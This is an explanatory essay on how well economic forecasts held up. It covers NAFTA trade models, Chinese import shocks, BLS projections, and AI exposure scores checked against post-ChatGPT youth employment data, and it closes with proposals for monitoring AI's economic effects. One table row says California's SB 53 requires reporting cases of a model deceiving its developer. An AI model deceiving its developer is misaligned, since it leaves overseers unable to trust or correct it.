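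The table shows how closely each method's predictions matched the growth of exports across industries.

| Exports | Brown-Deardorff-Stern | Share of barely traded goods |
|---|---|---|
| Canada to Mexico | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Canada to United States | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| Mexico to Canada | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Mexico to United States | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| United States to Canada | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| United States to Mexico | −0.06 | 0.47 |

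So a rule using one number per industry did better than a full model of three economies. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Kehoe had noticed the pattern in NAFTA's own trade figures before anyone turned it into a rule. For Mexico's total exports to its neighbours, the rule's correlation was only 0.04, much worse than the Sobarzo model's.

The United States' later agreements with Australia and Chile, and China's with Chile and New Zealand, are a better test. Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach set out the method in a 2017 survey and summarised the results the next year. Across the eight directions of trade in these four agreements, the correlation between predictions and outcomes averaged 0.00 for a standard GTAP model and 0.49 for the version using barely traded goods. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves about three-quarters of the variation between industries unexplained.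 Kehoe calls the rule "atheoretical". It can identify industries likely to grow, but it doesn't include wages or prices, so by itself it cannot show who will be better off.

In 2013, less than two years after a trade agreement between the United States and South Korea took effect, Kehoe and colleagues also published predictions for each industry's trade between the two countries. Later researchers can check these predictions without wondering whether Kehoe and colleagues already knew the outcome.

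### The modellers' reply

Modellers forecast the effect of removing certain tariffs with everything else unchanged, so they can fairly say that they never forecast what would happen to North American trade. But a great deal else changed. Krueger (1999), in *Trade Creation and Trade Diversion Under NAFTA*, pointed to Mexico's own tariff cuts and to its change of exchange-rate policy at the end of 1994, when the peso collapsed and Mexican goods became much cheaper abroad. NAFTA's effect over its first three years did not appear large by comparison.

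This is a good reply to the criticism that the models underpredicted the total. It explains the pattern across industries less well, because a cheap peso helps nearly all Mexican exporters, and outside shocks are unlikely to have wiped out the correlation in most directions of trade at once. The later agreements make that even less likely, because they involved other countries and other years.

Fox and colleagues at the US International Trade Commission offer a stronger reply. They simulated NAFTA again with newer models and data mostly from before the agreement. Across eight broad manufacturing industries, the GTAP model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.90 with the actual changes, depending on the elasticities. The correlation was 0.95 for a model in which producers differ in efficiency and 0.31 for the old Brown-Deardorff-Stern model. Perhaps the method was sound but the early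 1990s version of it was poor.

These results warrant caution because the researchers knew the outcome when they chose the models, and some of their trade-barrier figures date from 1999 to 2001. They also left trade between Canada and Mexico out of these correlations. It was only about 1 per cent of NAFTA trade, but none of the models could explain it, and barely traded goods were most common there.

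How accurate the predictions look also depends heavily on the measure. For American exports to Canada, the Brown-Deardorff-Stern predictions score 0.39 in the work of Kehoe and colleagues, who looked at export growth in 23 industries, and 0.95 in that of Fox and colleagues, who looked at changes in the American share of Canada's imports in eight. A forecast could therefore be right that American textiles would gain more of the Canadian market than paper, yet be little help to a maker of one kind of cloth. Even in the study with the higher score, the actual changes in the eight industries added up to nearly four times the predicted ones.

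### Workers who did not move

In the steel pipe example, the laid-off workers found other jobs. Standard trade models assumed that workers could move freely between industries, and usually between regions of a country. A model like that cannot predict a depressed town, because the town's residents would already have left or found other work.

In *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA* (2016), Shushanik Hakobyan and John McLaren found from American census data for 1990 and 2000 that wages grew much more slowly for blue-collar workers in the industries and areas most exposed to Mexican imports. In those areas this was true even of service workers, whose jobs did not compete with imports. An estimated average American gain of 0.1 per cent of GDP may be accurate, but it does not show how these workers fared.

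The best-known evidence concerns imports from China, which grew far more. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and followed them from 1990 to 2007. They used each area's initial mix of industries to calculate its exposure to Chinese imports. Because rising American demand could also have increased imports, they used China's exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth caused by changes in China.

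For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of an area's working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Few people moved away. More became unemployed or stopped looking for work, and spending on disability and other benefits rose. Chinese competition is estimated to explain about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment. A follow-up paper in 2021 found that employment in the exposed areas was still depressed in 2019, although the surge in imports had levelled off around 2010.

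Economists have largely accepted the local findings but still argue over the national total. If an exposed town loses 1,000 jobs relative to an unexposed one, it may have lost 1,000 while the other stayed the same, or it may have lost 500 while the other gained 500. A comparison between the towns gives the same result in both cases, but the country loses 1,000 jobs in the first and none in the second.

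Estimates of the total number of American jobs lost to Chinese imports differ. Daron Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) put the loss at 2 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including losses at suppliers and local businesses. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro (2019) used a general equilibrium model in which moving is costly, and found a loss of about 550,000 manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 but a gain for the country as a whole. Other researchers stress that cheap Chinese parts helped the American firms that buy them, and some find that total employment rose. These estimates cover different years and different sets of jobs, which explains part of the difference between them.

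The model by Caliendo and colleagues shows that general equilibrium models can include workers who stay put. Economists had assumed that workers moved easily, partly because this kept the mathematics manageable and partly because Americans had moved a lot in earlier decades. They added the difficulty of moving to their models only after someone had measured it, when most of the job losses had already happened.

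### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections

Forecasters can also make projections without the theory. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expected the number of bank tellers to grow in the 1980s, publishes ten-year projections for hundreds of occupations. It projects the labour force from population trends, then total output, then the output and employment of each industry. It then divides each industry's jobs among occupations, adjusting for new technology. It assumes the economy will be close to full employment in the final year.

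The Bureau also publishes evaluations of its old projections, and some compare the projections with naive baselines, such as the assumption that past trends will continue. The table shows the simplest baseline, no change, for total employment in millions, using the Bureau's figures.

| Projection | Bureau's forecast | No change | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 2000 | 136.2 | 118.1 | 145.6 |
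| 2000 to 2010 | 167.8 | 145.6 | 143.1 |
| 2010 to 2020 | 163.5 | 143.1 | 153.5 |

The Bureau's projection was clearly more accurate than the baseline for 2000, much less accurate for 2010 and about as accurate for 2020. Extending the previous period's growth rate would have given about 173 million for 2010 and 141 million for 2020, both further off than the Bureau's projections. The two large overestimates are easy to excuse because the financial crisis and then the pandemic left the economy far from full employment, but a student choosing a career in 2000 still had to live through the recession.

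Results for single occupations can be just as uneven. In its projections for 2000 to 2010, the Bureau expected the number of engineers who write application software to double, from 380,000 to 760,000. It later counted about 521,000 in 2010, under a slightly different job title. The Bureau was right that the occupation would grow quickly, but assuming no change would have come closer to the 2010 count. The same is true of its 1980s projection for bank tellers.

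The Bureau's method has one advantage over the trade models, which is that its mistakes are easy to find. Every couple of years it produces a figure for a named occupation in a named year. The NAFTA models were mostly static. They compared the economy before and after adjustment but gave no dates, so anyone checking them has to decide when the adjustment should have finished. Static models can't be tested on timing because they don't predict it.

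### When a wrong forecast is still useful

A model used in Spain in the 1980s shows how a conditional forecast can be useful even when it looks wrong. In 1986 Spain joined the European Community and replaced a complicated set of sales taxes with a value-added tax. *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (Kehoe, 2014) compares the model's predictions with what happened to consumer prices that year. When the model included only the tax changes, the correlation between its predictions and actual prices was −0.08. When researchers added the year's two big surprises, a poor harvest after a drought and a fall in the price of oil, the correlation rose to 0.94.

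The model was useless for forecasting prices, because the Spanish finance ministry would not have known about the drought in advance, but it described the effects of the tax very well. Its predictions from policy alone had a correlation of 0.99 with the outcome for tax revenue and other public finances, which the ministry presumably cared about most.

Rerunning a model with the shocks that actually occurred is a fair way to find out why a forecast failed. If the errors disappear, the assumptions about the outside world were wrong and the model may still be worth using. If they remain, as they probably would for goods with no previous trade, something is missing from the model itself. This test requires a record of the original assumptions, which is a good reason to publish them with the forecast.

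The trade models correctly predicted that trade would grow and that Mexico would change more than its neighbours. They were poor at predicting which industries would be affected, and worse at predicting how large the effects would be. But a map of exposed places needs none of the models' harder assumptions. Autor and colleagues built theirs from the mix of industries in each area at the start of the period and the growth of Chinese exports. The industry mix was available in 1990, and an official with a rough guess at export growth could have made a usable list of vulnerable towns without knowing how many jobs each would lose.

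As a precaution, Congress also set up a NAFTA programme of retraining and income support. Workers could apply after losing their jobs because of imports from Mexico or Canada or because their factory had moved there. The programme was small, and many displaced workers never used it, but it did not require anyone to predict which factories would close.

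## Employment since ChatGPT: what exposure scores predicted

An exposure score is meant to show how exposed an occupation is to AI, much as the map of import-exposed towns showed which places were exposed to trade with China. The best-known scores date from March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so economists can now compare them with more than three years of employment records.

### How an exposure score is made

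O*NET, a US government database, divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues asked whether a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for each task without making the result worse. A task gets the rating E0 if the model would not, E1 if a chatbot alone would, and E2 if the model would do so only with extra software built around it. GPT-4 rated every task, while people rated some of the tasks and more general descriptions of work activities.

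Suppose a customer service clerk has only six tasks. The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Tasks that O*NET labels as core count double.

| Task | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Answer written questions | 2 | E1 |
| Write a summary of each call | 2 | E1 |
| Correct a bill in the company's accounts system | 2 | E2 |
| Calm an angry caller | 2 | E0 |
| Draft suggestions for improving the service | 1 | E1 |
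| Inspect returned goods | 1 | E0 |

The E1 tasks have 5 of the 10 units of weight, so the narrowest score is 0.5. Counting the E2 task in full raises it to 0.7. Most later studies count E2 tasks at half because the software would require further investment, so this clerk scores 0.6. That half weight is assumed rather than measured, and it is the only part of the score that accounts for complementary investment.

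The human raters put translators' exposure at 82 per cent on the middle score. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that 19 per cent had at least half exposed.

They did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology, and their score does not distinguish tools that help a worker from tools that replace one. The clerk's score would be 0.6 whether a company used the technology to answer twice as many letters with the same staff or to close its call centre. They also warned that most of their analysis would be invalid if occupations cannot be broken down into separate tasks.

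The scores also depend on the rater. On the widest measure, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, while people rated only 15 that way. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the same rules and their average exposure scores differed 3.6-fold. This is a serious problem for forecasts that multiply by the score. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast, for example, starts with the share of exposed tasks, so doubling that share would double the predicted gain. It is less of a problem for studies that only rank occupations, since the ranking can stay the same when every score doubles. But the newer models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work, so rankings may also depend on the rater.

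### Scores based on what people use AI for

Other scores are based on records of use. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and separates those in which Claude does the task from those in which it helps a person do it, a distinction that Eloundou and colleagues did not make. The index also shows whether anyone has used AI for a task that it could do.

Nobody can calculate a use-based score before a model's release. The score also reflects the customers of one company. If hospitals forbid their staff to use Claude, medical tasks will look less exposed than they are, and a new hospital policy could change the score even if the model stayed the same.

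Neither kind of score is obviously the right one. Lund and colleagues cite research by Frank and colleagues that compared a decade of exposure measures and found that they correlated weakly with one another, sometimes negatively. No single measure predicted unemployment risk well. A weighted combination of five explained about 30 per cent of the variation in that risk between occupations.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

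The most closely watched test of the scores uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' scores, then compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT's launch.

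| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | about +4% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | about −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | about +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | about +10% |

The main result is that exposed occupations employ 19 per cent fewer 22- to 25-year-olds than they would if their young workforce had grown as fast as that of less exposed occupations. For every 100 young workers they had in 2022, exposed occupations now have 89 and less exposed ones have 110. Almost half of that gap of 21 is growth that the exposed occupations missed, and the rest is jobs that disappeared.

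There is no sign of economy-wide displacement. The figures for all ages show little effect because experienced workers in exposed occupations have no employment gap comparable to the one among less experienced workers.

The change came through hiring. Separations (workers leaving for any reason) fell at least as much in the exposed occupations as elsewhere, but they should have risen relative to other occupations if firms had been dismissing young people because of AI. Meanwhile, a gap in hiring opened after 2022, so layoff figures would not have shown most of the change. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 job cuts attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Such counts leave out graduates who were never hired, and they may include cuts that companies made because of poor sales but blamed on AI.

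Pay has hardly responded. Base salaries show little difference by age or exposure, but the payroll data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the most exposed jobs.

Under the use-based scores, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use of Claude leaned towards automation. Use that helps workers had no such association, but was linked to slightly faster growth for people over 40. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain. A March 2026 Anthropic study found a 14 per cent drop in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations, according to Digital Applied (2026). The drop was only marginally significant, and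 the study found no significant gap in unemployment.

### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and warn that they cannot tell from the data how much of the gap AI caused. Several other explanations fit the data poorly. The gap barely changes when they leave out computer occupations or account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home, so remote work is unlikely to explain all of it.

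Education is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs reduces the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

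Which figure is better depends on why graduate jobs are doing badly. If the pandemic damaged students' education and employers noticed, part of the 18 points has nothing to do with AI. But AI may also threaten graduates' jobs because it is good at what universities teach, in which case accounting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The data contain few cases that could separate these explanations, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 per cent graduates. Occupations with few graduates also show a gap between more and less exposed jobs, and in those occupations it extends to workers up to age 30, which is evidence against education as the full explanation.

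Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, gaining 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. It has since lost 30 points. The first 13 reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022, and the other 17 came later. A simple return to normal would not explain the later decline, but that does not show that AI caused it.

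The gap between the most and least exposed young workers is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national survey of households. It was 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is within the margin of error, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Part of the discrepancy may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Young people who would once have joined ADP's mostly large clients may also have found work elsewhere, in which case the payroll data would exaggerate the national loss.

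The study's headline figure is also now calculated differently. The August 2025 version reported a 13 per cent decline after allowing for events at individual firms. That calculation later proved sensitive to how the data were processed, and the authors now emphasise the simpler comparison. By that measure the shortfall was already 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has grown by 4 percentage points in eleven months, not the 6 that comparing the two headlines would suggest.

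### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

An exposure score measures where people could use AI, so a study based on it has to assume that employers in exposed occupations used AI. Danish data make it possible to check that assumption. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, software development and journalism. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of each person's job, hours and pay.

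Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's earnings changed after November 2022. They found no effect on earnings or hours by December 2024, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day and of those who said the tools saved them more than an hour a day.

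Early-career employment fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. The estimates suggest that adoption could have lowered young workers' share of jobs by at most a third of a percentage point at workplaces that encouraged it. About 43 per cent of workplaces did, so adoption could have lowered the national share by at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. The national share fell by about 0.6 points, so on these figures adoption explains less than a quarter of the fall and possibly none of it.

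The Danish and American studies thus found the same pattern but differ on its cause. The Danish records end 18 months earlier, before companies had much experience with AI agents, but that cannot explain the whole difference, because the American gap was already large in 2024.

More fundamentally, as with the towns hit by Chinese imports, the comparison cannot detect an effect common to both groups. If every firm expects AI to take over junior work and cuts graduate hiring by 10 per cent, whether or not it has bought a chatbot, the estimated effect is zero. The contrast between Danish workplaces was also rather weak, because about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them.

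Humlum and Vestergaard ran several checks to address this problem. They found that the exposed occupations kept a steady 20 per cent share of the country's hours and earnings, and that 99.5 per cent of people who did not use chatbots reported no effect on their pay. These results are reassuring about workers who already have jobs, but less informative about people who were never hired.

The survey did find adaptation that does not show up in pay records. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on entirely new work, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, usually for better-paid work. An exposure score would not reveal either change, because it is based only on the tasks an occupation had when O*NET described it.

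### The occupational mix and the missing office jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the labour market as a whole using a dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in every occupation's share of employment. If clerks fall from 10 to 8 per cent of workers and nurses rise from 10 to 12, the index is 2, so 2 per cent of workers would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. As Friedman describes it, the Yale team calculated the index from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, and compared the period since ChatGPT with the periods when the personal computer and the internet arrived.

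Brookings reported that the labour market was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of jobs was changing somewhat faster than in earlier periods, but the researchers, quoted in Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, said that this "is not a large difference and predates the widespread introduction of AI". By June 2026 they still saw no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

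This is compatible with the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall among those exposed workers is at most about 1 per cent of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19). An index of the whole economy could easily miss that, especially one based on a household survey with few young people in any single occupation. Friedman objects to the Yale study because occupational categories can stay the same while the work inside them changes, and the Danish evidence on new tasks supports him.

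In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a larger estimate. They found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers believe most of the missing workers were never hired, which fits the payroll data.

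The 1.5 million, however, is the gap between the actual number of jobs and a trend line extended about seven years past its data. If white-collar jobs would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly anyway, the expected number today would be about 1.15 million lower, which would remove most of the gap. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of it. The fall of 700,000 does not depend on the trend line, but it is measured from near the end of that boom, which makes it look worse.

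Official productivity figures are also inconclusive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had grown 2.1 per cent in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Growth would probably be faster if AI were already adding the 1.8 percentage points a year that Anthropic estimated for an economy that had fully adopted it. An effect as small as the one Acemoglu predicted would not show up in this figure.

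### Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs

Exposure scores don't include a timeline, but some people in the industry have offered one. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The forecast period does not end until May 2030.

A number that halves in five years falls by about 13 per cent a year. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, the nearest match in the payroll data, has fallen by about 3 per cent a year since ChatGPT's launch. The pace would have to quadruple, which is possible because the models are improving quickly and firms that have only slowed their hiring could still turn to layoffs.

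The unemployment prediction is a much bigger claim than the one about entry-level jobs. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so 10 per cent unemployment would mean 17 million out of work. That is more than half the number of white-collar jobs in the Burning Glass estimate, and most of those jobs are not entry-level. For unemployment to reach that level, AI would also have to displace a great many experienced workers, whose employment has not declined comparably so far.

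In 2030 an auditor will be able to check the unemployment rate in minutes. People will argue about the warning's other claim, because no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs and "could" allows almost any outcome. Amodei's defenders could also argue, like defenders of the Office of Technology Assessment, that a successful warning will look wrong, but they would have to show that a government had acted on it.

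### What the scores got right

If the payroll data are a fair guide, the 2023 scores identified occupations in which young people would later have trouble finding work. That is a success for a method that used only task descriptions and a judgement about a chatbot. Five other exposure measures give a similar pattern for workers aged 22 to 25, so the result does not depend on one team's ratings.

But the scores alone did not identify which workers would be affected. A 24-year-old and a 45-year-old in the same occupation have the same exposure score, yet their prospects have diverged since 2022. For example, 45-year-old accountants have mostly had little cause for worry so far, despite their occupation's score. Economists found this difference by age later, in payroll records. They have since suggested that AI replaces knowledge learned from books more easily than knowledge gained from experience.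 This explanation is plausible, and entry-level jobs have grown more slowly in occupations that rely on book learning, but that association is no longer significant once the calculation accounts for education.

The scores did not indicate how large the change would be or when it would happen, and they could not have shown that firms would stop hiring before they began dismissing staff. Hiring depends on what employers expect, how much it costs to dismiss someone and how many staff leave each year. A firm that loses a tenth of its juniors annually can shrink that group quickly without making anyone redundant. In 2023, an analyst could have combined the scores with turnover figures, which might have suggested looking for the effect in hiring. That would have improved the forecast without further testing of the models.

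### What would establish causation

The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned AI to firms. Even that would miss part of the effect, because a firm with AI may take customers from a firm without it, and the firm that loses customers may stop hiring. To capture this, researchers would have to randomly assign AI to whole local markets or industries, and few companies would agree to wait several years for a technology that their competitors can buy.

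Firm records are the next best source. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that the businesses most affected by the arrival of AI replaced each dollar of spending on labour with about three cents of spending on AI. This is fairly direct evidence that these firms substituted AI for labour, but the paper cautions that it does not show a fall in total employment, since demand for other workers may rise. Firms also choose when to adopt AI. A company that expects a bad year might buy AI and freeze hiring for the same reason, which would make it look as though the AI had caused the freeze.

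To get around this, researchers need something that changes firms' access to AI but is otherwise unrelated to their prospects. For example, a software supplier might switch on an AI feature for its customers in alphabetical order, or a model might work well in one language a year before another. If junior hiring followed the same trend in both groups before either had access, then fell first in the group that got access first, AI would be by far the most likely cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline among exposed young workers is steepest in the states that use Claude most, but those states may differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

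The rival explanations are also testable. If high interest rates were responsible, hiring in exposed occupations should have begun to recover when rates fell, but by June 2026 it had not. If the pandemic harmed students' education, the gap should narrow as later classes graduate. If remote work makes juniors harder to train, the gap should be smaller at firms that have brought everyone back to the office.

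No existing source has everything these tests need. ADP's records are large and up to date, but the firms in them are anonymous, so researchers can't tell which ones have adopted AI. The American household surveys record age and occupation but reach too few people each month. Researchers in Denmark can link data on employers, workers and AI use, and another round of their survey could extend the comparison into the period when companies began using agents. They would have to ask employers about their plans as well as their tools, because a firm may stop hiring graduates in anticipation of AI without having bought any.

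## Proposals to monitor AI's economic effects after release

Economists studying AI's effect on young workers have had to combine payroll records, household surveys and chat logs collected for other purposes. Since 2024, researchers and legislators have proposed better ways to do post-deployment monitoring, the systematic collection of evidence on a model's use and effects after release. The proposals differ mainly in who would have to supply the evidence.

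### Three kinds of data and who holds them

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the evidence into three kinds. Integration data show which companies and industries have built a model into their products or work. Usage data show what people do with it. Impact and incident data show the consequences, from accidents to changes in employment. The paper recommends that governments link all three, because a single figure is weak evidence of cause.

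Suppose accounting firms start hiring fewer trainees. The cloud company that runs the AI model could report that accounting firms' use of it has tripled. The company that makes their tax software could see that staff used to ask the model about single deductions and now give it whole returns. A payroll company could see that the firms hired a fifth fewer trainees. None of these facts alone would show that AI had replaced trainees. Someone would have to match the records firm by firm and check whether the firms that handed over whole returns were the ones that cut hiring. Even if they were, a bad year for accounting might explain both the greater use of AI and the drop in hiring.

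Nobody outside these firms can currently do this. Customers expect the cloud company to keep their data confidential, and a software company would rather not show its rivals which industries buy its products. If a firm runs an open model on its own machines, outside companies may have no record of its use. Stein and colleagues therefore suggest that governments begin with modest requests, such as for total use by industry and region. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer its surveys.

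An AI developer can link all three kinds of data for its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August 2026, agents were working six interactive hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement than before. Other firms may follow, but Anthropic is unusual because it sells the product it was studying and was growing very fast. Because of that growth, a smaller share of junior hires need not mean fewer of them.

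### What developers' usage reports show

Anthropic publishes the most detailed regular data on AI use in the Anthropic Economic Index, which is also the source of the use-based exposure scores. Claude answers set questions about anonymised transcripts, and Anthropic publishes the totals. Since January 2026, the questions have covered how complex the task was, how skilled the user and the AI were, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the task was for work, study or personal use.

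If someone asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, the index counts the conversation as automation, because the user contributes little beyond instructions. It also assigns the task to an occupation that normally does it. It cannot show whether the user sent the email, spent an hour rewriting it, or used to have an assistant write such emails.

The latest edition, which Anthropic published in June 2026, adds a label for what each conversation produced. In the company's chat and Cowork apps, the most common outputs were explanations (17 per cent of conversations), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). About 35 per cent of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

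When people wrote a blog post or article in the chat apps, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, but in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session had one human prompt. People also delegated more in Claude Code when both products ran the same model. How much work people delegate therefore depends partly on the product around the model. This matters for release tests because the product can change without a new model release.

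Anthropic also surveyed its users and linked about 9,700 answers to records of their use of Claude. Only 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 per cent. These users are far from typical, since about 30 per cent work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees, and only 12 per cent are women. The survey also exposed a weakness in the index, because it showed that the tasks people give Claude are a poor guide to their jobs. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 per cent of sessions.

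OpenAI and outside economists published a comparable study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025. By mid-2025, about 73 per cent of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Writing was the most common task at work. Programming made up only about 4 per cent of messages, whereas code and technical work accounted for about a sixth of the Claude conversations. The studies are a year apart and count different things, and OpenAI's left out business accounts. Even so, an economist who had only one of the studies would get a rather different idea of what people use AI for than an economist who had only the other.

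Logs like these also omit what happens after a conversation ends and what people do with a competitor's model. If a thousand firms switched from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic's data would show a fall in use even though none of them had stopped using AI. People who lose work may not appear in any log. If an accountant uses AI instead of hiring a trainee, the logs record only the accountant's use.

The companies also have a conflict of interest, because they sell the product, choose the questions and hold the transcripts. In the June edition, the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, a finding that favours Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that enthusiasts may delegate more, and it also published the less flattering result about its own junior hiring. But outsiders can analyse only the published totals, so they cannot check Claude's labels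 against the conversations. A statistical office could do this if it had confidential access to a sample.

### Monitoring standards and incident laws

In March 2026 a centre within NIST, the US government's standards agency, published *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. It gives three reasons to monitor: to confirm that a system works reliably in real conditions, to catch outputs nobody foresaw, and to notice unexpected consequences where people use it. Economic adaptation fits under the third. The researchers found that methods and even common terms were still immature, and practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance. The study may lead to standards, but it does not oblige anyone to collect data.

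The European code of practice requires developers that sign it to keep looking after release for evidence that a model's systemic risks have become unacceptable, for example by collecting users' feedback and giving independent evaluators free access. However, the code lists economic security only as a risk to consider, so a developer that decides its model poses no such risk need not monitor for it.

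Developers must also report serious incidents under the European code and under laws in California and New York.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European code | Deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
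| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |

A slow fall in hiring would not count under any of them. California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion of damage to property in a single incident. If 20,000 graduates each missed out on a job paying $50,000, they would together lose $1 billion in a year, but with no incident or damage to property. A collapse in translators' fees would also go unreported, as would banks' growing dependence on one AI supplier, at least until the supplier failed. Requiring developers to notify the state within 72 hours makes sense for accidents, which have a date and a place, but not for gradual changes such as law firms hiring fewer juniors.

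### What employers would have to report

Several legislators want employers to report how AI affects their workforces. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in the US Congress. Listed companies, federal agencies and some large private firms would have to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained for reasons "substantially due" to AI. They would also report posts they had decided not to fill. The Labor Department would publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter.

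The bill counts an unfilled post only if someone held it during the previous quarter. A firm that dropped a plan to create 20 trainee posts would therefore have nothing to report. This is a serious gap, because almost half of the shortfall among young workers in the payroll data comes from growth that did not happen in the exposed occupations.

Since March 2025, New York has required companies that file its compulsory notice of a large layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year and none ticked it. Nationally, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts in 2026 for which employers cited AI, or 21 per cent of all announced cuts (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

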